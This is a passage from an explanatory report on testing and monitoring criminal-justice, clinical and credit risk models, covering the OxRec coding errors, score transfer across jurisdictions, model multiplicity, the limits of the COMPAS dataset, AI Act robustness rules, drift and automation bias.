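| Category from the probation service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
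| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The published summaries of this result differ. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, reports that about a quarter of recommendations had a wrong risk estimate. State secretary Claudia van Bruggen told parliament that the share was about 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026).

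Her figures are the sums of the "too low" and "too high" rows. The share with an error in at least one of the two categories is between 21% (if every violent error coincided with a general one) and 27% (if none did). "A quarter" could be the share with either error, or a loose rounding of 21%.

A bigger problem is that none of these figures is a share of real people. The calculation counted every combination once, however rare it is among the people probation officers assess. It also had to include combinations with and without severe mental illness, presumably in equal numbers, to capture the effect of leaving that illness out. Severe mental illness must be much rarer than that in practice, and ignoring it always lowers the estimate, so the calculation probably exaggerates how often OxRec underestimated risk. The true share of wrong categories could be higher or lower than 21%. Rerunning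 a year of real assessments through both versions would give a much better estimate, if the probation service has kept the inputs.

OxRec's effect on sentences is even harder to establish. Officers' final judgement matched its category in 78% of cases, but they might have reached the same view without it. They had some encouragement to follow it, because the software showed the estimate just before asking for their own judgement, and a training podcast compared that judgement to tossing a coin. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can now reconstruct what officers would have advised without OxRec. The probation service stopped using it on 12 February 2026, at least for now.

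### A test with a few dozen cases

OxRec's formulas and weights were public, so the probation service could have found all three faults before anyone used the software. A tester uses the published formula to calculate the estimate for an invented person, enters the same person's details into the software and compares the two numbers. The tester then changes one answer at a time and repeats the comparison.

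OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a method for predicting how soon an event happens. In its usual form, the chance of reoffending within a given period is

$$p=1-S^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots)},$$

where $S$ is the chance that a reference person does not reoffend in that period, each $x$ is an answer and each $\beta$ is its weight. Suppose someone who doesn't misuse drugs has a 30% chance of reoffending. Changing only the drug answer should raise that to 46.8%, but with the faulty weight the software would return 44.9%. (This ignores a later adjustment of the formula to Dutch data.) The tester could even work out which weight the software was using, because

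$$\ln(-\ln(1-p_1))-\ln(-\ln(1-p_0))=\beta,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the estimates before and after the change.

A tester who tried only a prisoner with a three-month stay would have got the right formula, because the two faults cancelled out. The test cases should therefore include someone who hasn't been in prison and a prisoner from each band for length of stay. A few dozen cases would be enough to cover every answer on the form with both formulas.

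A flip-rate test would probably have missed the swap, because it only compares the software's outputs with each other. If a tester adds a typing error to a record and the category stays the same, the software passes even if the category was wrong both times. The expected answer has to come from outside the software, ideally from a person who works from the publication and hasn't seen the code.

This test assumes that each answer is defined the same way on the form as in the formula. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that 11 of the 13 definitions differed from the originals. A tester could take a few hundred files of people with unpaid work, run each with "yes" and then "no" for employment, and count how many risk categories change.

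The Inspectorate found no coding errors in the three simpler tools, which Dutch officers use for sex offenders and which only add up whole points. The manuals call for a combined score when officers use more than one of these tools, but the software doesn't calculate it. Officers have to do this themselves, and a test of the software alone would miss any mistakes they make.

### The same score in another county

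Even when the software and its inputs are correct, a risk score can mislead if people with the same score behave differently in different places. The Public Safety Assessment was meant to work anywhere in the United States, and its developers built it on cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In their data, police rearrested 55% of released defendants who had the highest score for new criminal activity.

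The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compares that figure with court data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Only 24% of the defendants with the same score whom the county released between October 2017 and December 2018 were charged with a new offence before their case ended.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because police can arrest someone whom prosecutors never charge. Selective labels also complicate the comparison, since pretrial reoffending can be observed only among defendants who are released. More than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges presumably detained those they worried about most. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If judges released half of the top scorers and 24% of those released reoffended, 86% of the other half would have had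 to reoffend if released for the overall rate to reach 55%.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) uses Cook County as an example of distribution shift and concludes that the tool "fails catastrophically in some areas". It attributes this to local crime patterns that differ from the national average. That explanation may be wrong, because Cook County doesn't look unusual. Bao and colleagues cite a validation in Kentucky in which 26% of people with the highest risk scores were rearrested. Since the rate is about a quarter in two such different places, the developers' figure of 55% needs explaining at least as much as Cook County's 24%. The developers may have counted arrests differently, or their data may have come from places that released fewer people.

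Kapoor and colleagues rely on a different comparison, for violent crime, in which Cook County's rate was ten times lower. This comparison is weaker because the numbers are so small. About 1% of released defendants with the tool's violence flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of those without it. The flagged group had twice the risk, but about 99% of the people in it faced no such charge.

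Even if the tool still ranks people correctly, it will mislead a judge who thinks a score of 6 means a 55% risk when it means 24%. A sample of 200 released defendants with the top score is enough to check the local rate. If 24% is the rate in that sample, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 30%, which rules out 55%. New Mexico's experience suggests that finding 200 usable records may be harder than analyzing them.

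Reforms can make a tool less accurate, just as moving it to a new county can. The Appeal cites studies in which text message reminders cut missed court dates by up to 25%. If reminders lower a county's rate of missed court dates from 20% to 15%, a tool built on older cases will overstate the risk, even though defendants' records haven't changed.

### One person, several risk levels

In *State v. Gordon*, a case before the Supreme Court of Iowa, a pre-sentence report put the same man at high risk of another sexual offence according to one tool, SOTIPS, and at average risk according to another, STATIC-99R. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce what it calls *predictive inconsistency*, which arises when different but equally justifiable choices in a tool's design give the same person different scores.

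Some of the disagreement in that case may have been only in the labels, since SOTIPS has three risk levels and STATIC-99R has five. Dutch probation officers have the same problem, because "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R but at 50% on OxRec's scale for general reoffending. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of rearrest for people labeled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Testers should therefore compare probabilities of the same outcome over the same period before concluding that two tools disagree.

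To measure real inconsistency, Greene and colleagues propose listing the reasonable choices at each stage of building a tool, such as how to define reoffending and which statistical method to use. Developers then build a version for every combination and report the range of scores for each person. Three definitions, two follow-up periods and four methods, for example, would produce 24 versions. The range is only a lower bound on the inconsistency, because no list of reasonable choices is complete.

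In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied risk assessment in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to support decisions on parole and prison conditions. They assembled data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and recorded whether each person went back to prison for a new crime within five years. They then produced 78 simple scoring models that were about equally accurate on the training data but weighted the facts differently, and ran them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

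If $r$ of $K$ models predict that someone will reoffend, the chance that two models picked at random agree about that person is

$$1-\frac{r(K-r)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

Agreement was measured as the share of model pairs that made the same prediction for a person. With 78 models, it ranges from 49% when they split evenly to 100% when they are unanimous. The average over everyone in the test was 91%. It would be only 54% if each model were wrong about 35% of people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible across people.

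All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the other 30%, around 570 people, at least one equally good model would change the prediction. Across everyone, a person's prediction has about a 9% chance of changing if the prison picks another model at random. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the decision threshold.

The 91% figure probably overstates how much equally accurate models agree in general. Singh and Castillo kept only models with similar error rates across groups, and required that no unfavourable fact lower a person's score. They acknowledge that these conditions may have made the models more alike. All 78 models also used the same outcome, data and type of formula, which are among the choices Greene and colleagues would vary.

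Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. In the test group, roughly 200 fewer people were wrongly flagged and 77 more reoffenders were missed. Legislators, more than testers, should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

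The training data also partly explains the policy's success. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already returned to prison, because it was too early to know whether the others would. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data tend to overpredict reoffending, and taking the lowest score partly corrects this. The researchers note that any newly trained tool faces the same delay in getting outcome data. When they left those years out, accuracy fell.

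RisCanvi, as it now operates, was right about 71.5% of the test group. This is only slightly better than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which would have been right for about 71%. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended.

### Why COMPAS data makes a poor benchmark

Few researchers can get prison or court records like these, so many use a public file instead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants along with their later arrests. The file became a standard test in fairness research, although Bao and colleagues argue that it is a bad choice.

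One fault in the file raises the rearrest rate. ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people whom police hadn't rearrested, but not for people whom they had. Suppose police rearrested 360 of 1,000 people followed for two years, and have rearrested 150 of another 500 followed for only one year. The rule keeps those 150 but drops the other 350 in their group. The file then shows 510 rearrests among 1,150 people, or 44%, compared with 36% among people with full follow-up. Singh and Castillo trained their models on data with much the same imbalance, but tested them on a year with complete outcomes.

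The two-year follow-up period also extends beyond the end of many people's cases. A pretrial tool is supposed to predict what happens before the case closes, so a later arrest shouldn't count against it. It is also unclear how ProPublica handled people who stayed in jail. If it removed many of them, the data include too few people with high scores, which can distort any measure of how well the scores predict.

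The file records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offences. Police patrol some neighbourhoods far more heavily than others, so two people who do the same thing may have different chances of being recorded as reoffenders. A study that adds random errors to these outcomes to test how a model copes with bad labels therefore has no error-free baseline, because the original labels already contain an unknown number of errors.

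Tests that count how often a changed input flips a model's prediction don't need outcomes, so they avoid some of these faults. But the COMPAS file is still of little use for them. It briefly summarizes each person's criminal history but doesn't record the choices officials made, such as which of two charges to book or how to score an interview answer. A tester can change three earlier arrests to four, but can't tell from the file whether a clerk would ever make that mistake. Researchers also usually test a model they trained themselves, because the file contains COMPAS's scores but not its formula.

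A court would learn more by rechecking its own assessments. It could take 200 recent ones and have a second member of staff fill in each form again from the original records, without seeing the first version. If 20 recommendations change, the flip rate from ordinary recording differences is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. The court should then review each of those 20 forms, since a single ambiguous question may have caused most of the changes.

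## Setting a pass mark and testing again after release

A tester who reports a flip rate of 4% still has to say whether that is acceptable. That depends on the consequences of the changed decisions, how often the error behind them occurs, and how consistent the existing process is. The RISED package's default limit of 5% is not based on any of these factors, so a hospital that adopts it unchanged has not worked out what flip rate is acceptable.

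### Turning a flip rate into a decision

Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Its staff judge that delaying an urgent message does 20 times as much harm as rushing a routine one, which mostly takes up a nurse's time. They collect messages that the clinic's nurses and two candidate models all sort correctly, then add typing errors. Both models sort the altered messages. The nurses sort them too, a few weeks after seeing the originals. Each delayed urgent message counts for 20 points and each rushed routine one for 1.

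| | Urgent, wrongly delayed | Routine, wrongly rushed | Flip rate | Harm per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 23 |
| Model A | 0.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 19 |
| Model B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 41 |

Model B has the lowest flip rate but does the most harm. The clinic could set the pass mark at 23 points, which matches its own nurses' performance, and add a separate limit of 1% on delayed urgent messages. Model A meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the size of the test. If it delayed 5 messages in 1,000, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 1.2%, which is above the limit, but if it delayed 10 in 2,000, the upper end would be about 0.9%.

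The result also depends on the figure of 20. If the staff had chosen 10, the nurses would score 13 and Model A would score 14, so the model would fail. Someone who had already seen the table and wanted Model A could easily find reasons to prefer 20. The clinic should set the weights, the limits, the changes to test and the number of cases before anyone runs the model.

An organization should also decide in advance what happens if its model fails. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017 and has since withdrawn, sensibly suggested that a bank whose model proved unstable could modify it, rely on it less, limit where staff use it or develop a new approach. The FDIC also wanted the people who validate a model to have no stake in whether it passes.

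Human inconsistency is a useful comparison because it can be large, as it was among the experts who outlined brain tumours and the medical students in MedPerturb. A clinic that demanded perfect stability would reject models that are steadier than its own staff. The people and the model have to be tested on the same altered cases, because how often two nurses disagree about one message doesn't show how often a typing error changes one nurse's decision.

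Matching the staff may still not be enough, because a model repeats its mistakes. If one nurse in 20 takes lower-case messages less seriously, a patient who writes that way will probably reach a different nurse next time. A model that treats those messages as less serious will do so every time the patient writes, so the pass mark should hold for each group of patients as well as overall. Xian and colleagues note that some uses need a minimum level of robustness for every case. A chatbot that recommends doses is an obvious candidate, because one wrong answer could kill a patient even if its average performance is good.

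### What the rules require

None of the main rules on these models sets a maximum flip rate, or any other general number for robustness.

| Rule | Legal force | Manipulated inputs | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Protection required "where appropriate" | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled devices | Recommendations | Listed as a cybersecurity threat | Plan for monitoring after release |
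| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Not enforceable | No specific test | Tests on later periods, and monitoring |
| California's SB 36 | Binding on pretrial agencies | No specific test | Only through regular revalidation |

The EU has the most demanding written requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, "high-risk" AI systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with them. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples. They have to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare robustness, so a hospital could receive a new model's AUROC and still have to ask for its flip rate.

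The article's duty to resist manipulation concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A hacker clearly fits that description, but a loan applicant who overstates their income or a police officer who books too many charges may not, since the lender and the jail ask them for the information. The duty on errors and inconsistencies may cover some of these cases instead. Under either reading, a lender has a financial reason to test for false incomes.

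The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the National Law Review, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

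Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives private lenders a reason not to redesign a credit model that has become less accurate since its release. The model probably needs a redesign, but that could subject it to the full set of duties. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

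Technical standards should eventually define "appropriate level" in terms a tester can check. According to the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, an organisation that follows the official standards may presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

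The draft European standard on accuracy and robustness matters most here, but it is hard to trace. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes the draft, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, gave the same number to a draft on transparency. It named no European standard on accuracy and robustness, but it named only 17 of the 35 in development, so the work may continue under another number. A finished standard covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its work.

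A draft on cybersecurity was further along. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German catalogue entry from June, the draft covers adversarial examples and offers "objective criteria" for judging whether a protective measure achieves its goal. Testers can also consult an existing international series on the robustness of neural networks, but many credit models and most pretrial tools aren't neural networks.

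In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, and it lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among cybersecurity threats. Separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get planned updates authorised in advance if it specifies how it will test them and which results will be acceptable. This amounts to setting a pass mark before testing, although the manufacturer proposes the mark and the FDA reviews it.

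US bank supervisors have moved in the opposite direction from the EU. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, in a joint decision with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the change also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

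The old guidance came close to describing a perturbation test. In its version, the FDIC advised banks to make small changes to a model's inputs, where appropriate, and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. It also suggested changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values. It wanted banks to repeat such checks periodically and review every model at least once a year.

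The new version keeps tests on later periods, comparisons of predictions with outcomes, and monitoring. It drops the passages on changing inputs and the yearly minimum, and leaves banks to set their own performance thresholds. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that assesses loan applications. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) announces a future request for information on model risk, so the guidance may change again.

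California's Senate Bill 36 required pretrial agencies to validate their risk assessment tools by July 2021 and regularly afterwards. Sacramento County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) quotes the law, which defines "validate" as measuring a tool's accuracy and reliability, and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. "Reliability" could well include whether two staff members fill in the form the same way, but the county's list of methods does not include that check.

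The county took its standard from a 2013 review of correctional tools, which rates an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63 as "fair", 0.64 to 0.70 as "good" and anything higher as "excellent". A tool only slightly better than chance can therefore be rated "fair". Sacramento's results were good for missed court dates and fair for every other outcome. A county that wants to set a limit on errors also has to choose which outcome to count first, because the rates differ widely. Among the released defendants in the study, 37.3% were arrested again before their case ended, 16.2% faced new charges and 11.7% were convicted of a new offence, although the records of charges and convictions were incomplete.

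### Whether a formula from the 1970s counts as AI

The EU's duties apply only to "AI systems", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes the older statistical tools that courts and lenders use. OxRec, the Dutch probation tool whose software had swapped formulas, has become the test case. It uses Cox regression, a method introduced in 1972 to study survival times. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec is a high-risk AI system and that three simpler tools for sex offenders aren't AI.

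*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), published in a Dutch law journal, examines that conclusion. Everyone agrees that OxRec doesn't learn while in use, but the Act doesn't require an AI system to do so. The dispute is about *inference*, the ability to derive from data how to produce an output. The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec has this ability because its developers calculated the weights from records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, just as other machine learning models learn from labelled examples.

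The best argument against counting OxRec as an AI system is that its developers chose which facts count and how to combine them, so the calculation supplied only the weights. A neural network can find such combinations without being given them, for instance that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. Bijlsma and colleagues aren't fully persuaded by this distinction, because naive Bayes, a common method for filtering spam, also estimates only weights, and most people call it machine learning. They think purpose is a better criterion. Classical statistics is mostly used to explain relationships, whereas OxRec predicts what individuals will do, and the Act gives predictions as an example of an AI system's output.

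They also find the Inspectorate's treatment of the three simpler tools unconvincing. It excluded them because people devised their scoring rules, but the exception for human-made rules seems intended for software such as a database filter, and these tools are also based on statistical research. A form that staff fill in on paper would fall outside the Act anyway, because it covers only machine-based systems.

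A broad reading of the Act's definition of AI could bring in much of the everyday statistics used in medicine, education and finance, though only some uses would count as high-risk. A narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's freedom, which the Act was explicitly meant to regulate. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

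If OxRec is an AI system, its provider will have to meet every requirement in Article 15, including resilience to errors and protection against manipulation. Otherwise, the Act imposes none of those duties. But any of the four tools could contain programming mistakes, however the law classifies it, and checking the software against the published scoring rules would expose them. A probation service, or a lender with an old-fashioned scorecard, therefore gains little by waiting for the court before testing.

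### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

A model that passed before release can fail later because its inputs, users or the world have changed. Researchers seldom plan for this. *A Scoping Review of AI/ML Algorithm Updating Practices for Model Continuity* (2025) found that only 9% of 390 studies of clinical models stated an intention to update the model or a method for doing so. Since 98% of the models were still in research, the figure reflects what researchers do more than what hospitals do.

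Input checks give the earliest warning because they need no outcomes. Each week or month, software can count missing fields, unknown codes and impossible values, and compare the spread of each input with the spread in the data used to build the model. Banks often summarise the comparison with the *population stability index*. If $q_i$ is the share of cases in band $i$ when the developers built the model, and $p_i$ is the share now, the index is

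$$\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the shares of applicants with low, middle and high incomes were once 30%, 40% and 30%, and are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The index is about 0.07. A common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1 and worry above 0.25, but those limits are conventions and aren't based on how much harm a change would do.

The index can also miss serious errors. If a fault moves 2% of patients from the middle band of a blood test to the lowest, the index is only about 0.002, even though the model may be wrong about all of those patients. Counting impossible values, or readings that have changed tenfold since the previous day, is more likely to find such a fault.

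A tool's inputs can change greatly for reasons unrelated to the people it assesses. In April 2020, California's courts set bail at $0 for most lesser charges because of the pandemic. Sacramento County reports that many people who would otherwise have had a risk assessment were released without one. The same tool was now assessing a different group, so a validation from the previous year would have been a doubtful guide to its performance.

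Outcome checks are slower but more conclusive. A lender can add up the predicted risks of a group of borrowers and compare the total with the number who defaulted. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk, about 50 should default, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 64, so 70 defaults would need explaining. This assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, so a lender should look at the economy before blaming the model. While waiting for defaults, the lender can watch for earlier signs such as missed first payments.

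Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured this kind of decline in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in patients at US veterans' hospitals and checked them over the following nine years. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk, largely because kidney damage had become less common. The overestimates grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

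A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen nothing wrong. With a fixed decision threshold, it would have flagged more and more patients who would not develop kidney damage. Adjusting the threshold or recalculating the risks from recent data might have fixed this without a new model.

### When to test again

A yearly test is a reasonable minimum for a model that affects treatment, credit or liberty, but some events should trigger one immediately. They include a new scanner or laboratory, a redesigned form, a software update, a different threshold, a new group of patients or borrowers, and any policy change that affects whom the model assesses. Providers sometimes update a language model without changing the name customers use to access it, so a hospital should regularly rerun a fixed set of questions even if nothing seems to have changed.

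The institution can repeat the perturbation tests in a day because it already has the altered cases. It should add cases from complaints and correction logs, since these contain errors the first test missed, and replace some old cases in case the developers have tuned the model to them. After an update, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those on which they disagree.

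### How a model changes its own evidence

A model's decisions affect the data that later tests rely on. This is usually called a *feedback loop*, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it as one source of distribution shift. Lenders and courts face the problem of selective labels, because they see outcomes only for the people they lend to or release. In medicine, a good warning can prevent the event it predicts and so look like a false alarm in later tests.

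Suppose a sepsis model raises 1,000 alerts, and 300 of those patients would develop sepsis without help. Nurses respond quickly and prevent 100 of the cases. The records then show 200 cases among 1,000 alerts, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 30%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will underestimate the risk to such patients and may stop raising alerts for them.

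Article 15 requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Feedback loops can also affect a model that a hospital retrains every few years, though the requirement may not cover it. The simplest precaution is to record what staff did after each alert, so that an analyst can at least separate patients who received early treatment from those who didn't.

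Random variation gives better evidence where it is acceptable. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants just on the wrong side of the threshold and see how many repay, which its other records can't show. It will lose some money on them. A hospital can't withhold alerts about dying patients to get cleaner data, but it can introduce a new model ward by ward, in random order, and compare the wards. The Utah trial similarly randomized whether a judge would see the tool's output.

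### The person who acts on the output

When a person makes the final decision, the harm from a wrong score depends on how that person responds. They may notice the mistake, or they may abandon a correct judgement because of it. Testing the model alone can't show which will happen.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw a suggested rating for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

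| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in this experiment, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, often enough that an attentive reader might have become suspicious. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch a model's mistakes should at least check whether they do.

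The tester can use the robustness test to measure how much of the model's instability reaches patients. The tester takes cases in which a perturbation flipped the model's decision, randomly gives each doctor the original output, the altered output or no output, and compares the doctors' final decisions. The doctors should work at their normal speed and with their usual records, because a doctor who has five spare minutes and knows that the test contains errors will find more of them.

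Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges' sentencing decisions in Virginia, where guidelines use a risk score to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for some people convicted of nonviolent felonies. They compared otherwise similar people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

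A tester can use this comparison to make a rough estimate of the consequences of flips. If a recording error pushes 100 people just over Virginia's cut-off, about six more of them will probably go to jail or prison. Those six would be seriously harmed, and many of the others would receive longer sentences. The estimate holds only near the cut-off and assumes that the judge doesn't notice the error.

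Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. They also systematically departed from the tool by showing leniency towards young defendants, to whom it gave high scores. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

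The old US bank guidance treated frequent overrides as a likely sign that a model needs revision, but that would have been the wrong conclusion in Virginia. The tool there correctly linked youth to a higher risk of reoffending, while judges have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, whatever the risk. An agency should therefore ask staff to record why they overrode a recommendation. "The record is wrong" is evidence about the model's inputs, but "the defendant is 19" may only mean that the judge has a different aim from the one the tool was designed for.

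Overrides can also introduce a bias that testing the model alone would not detect. Judges in Virginia were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded to it most. They also found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the tool less over time, so a court that measured its judges' responses in the first year would need to measure them again later, even if the tool had not changed.
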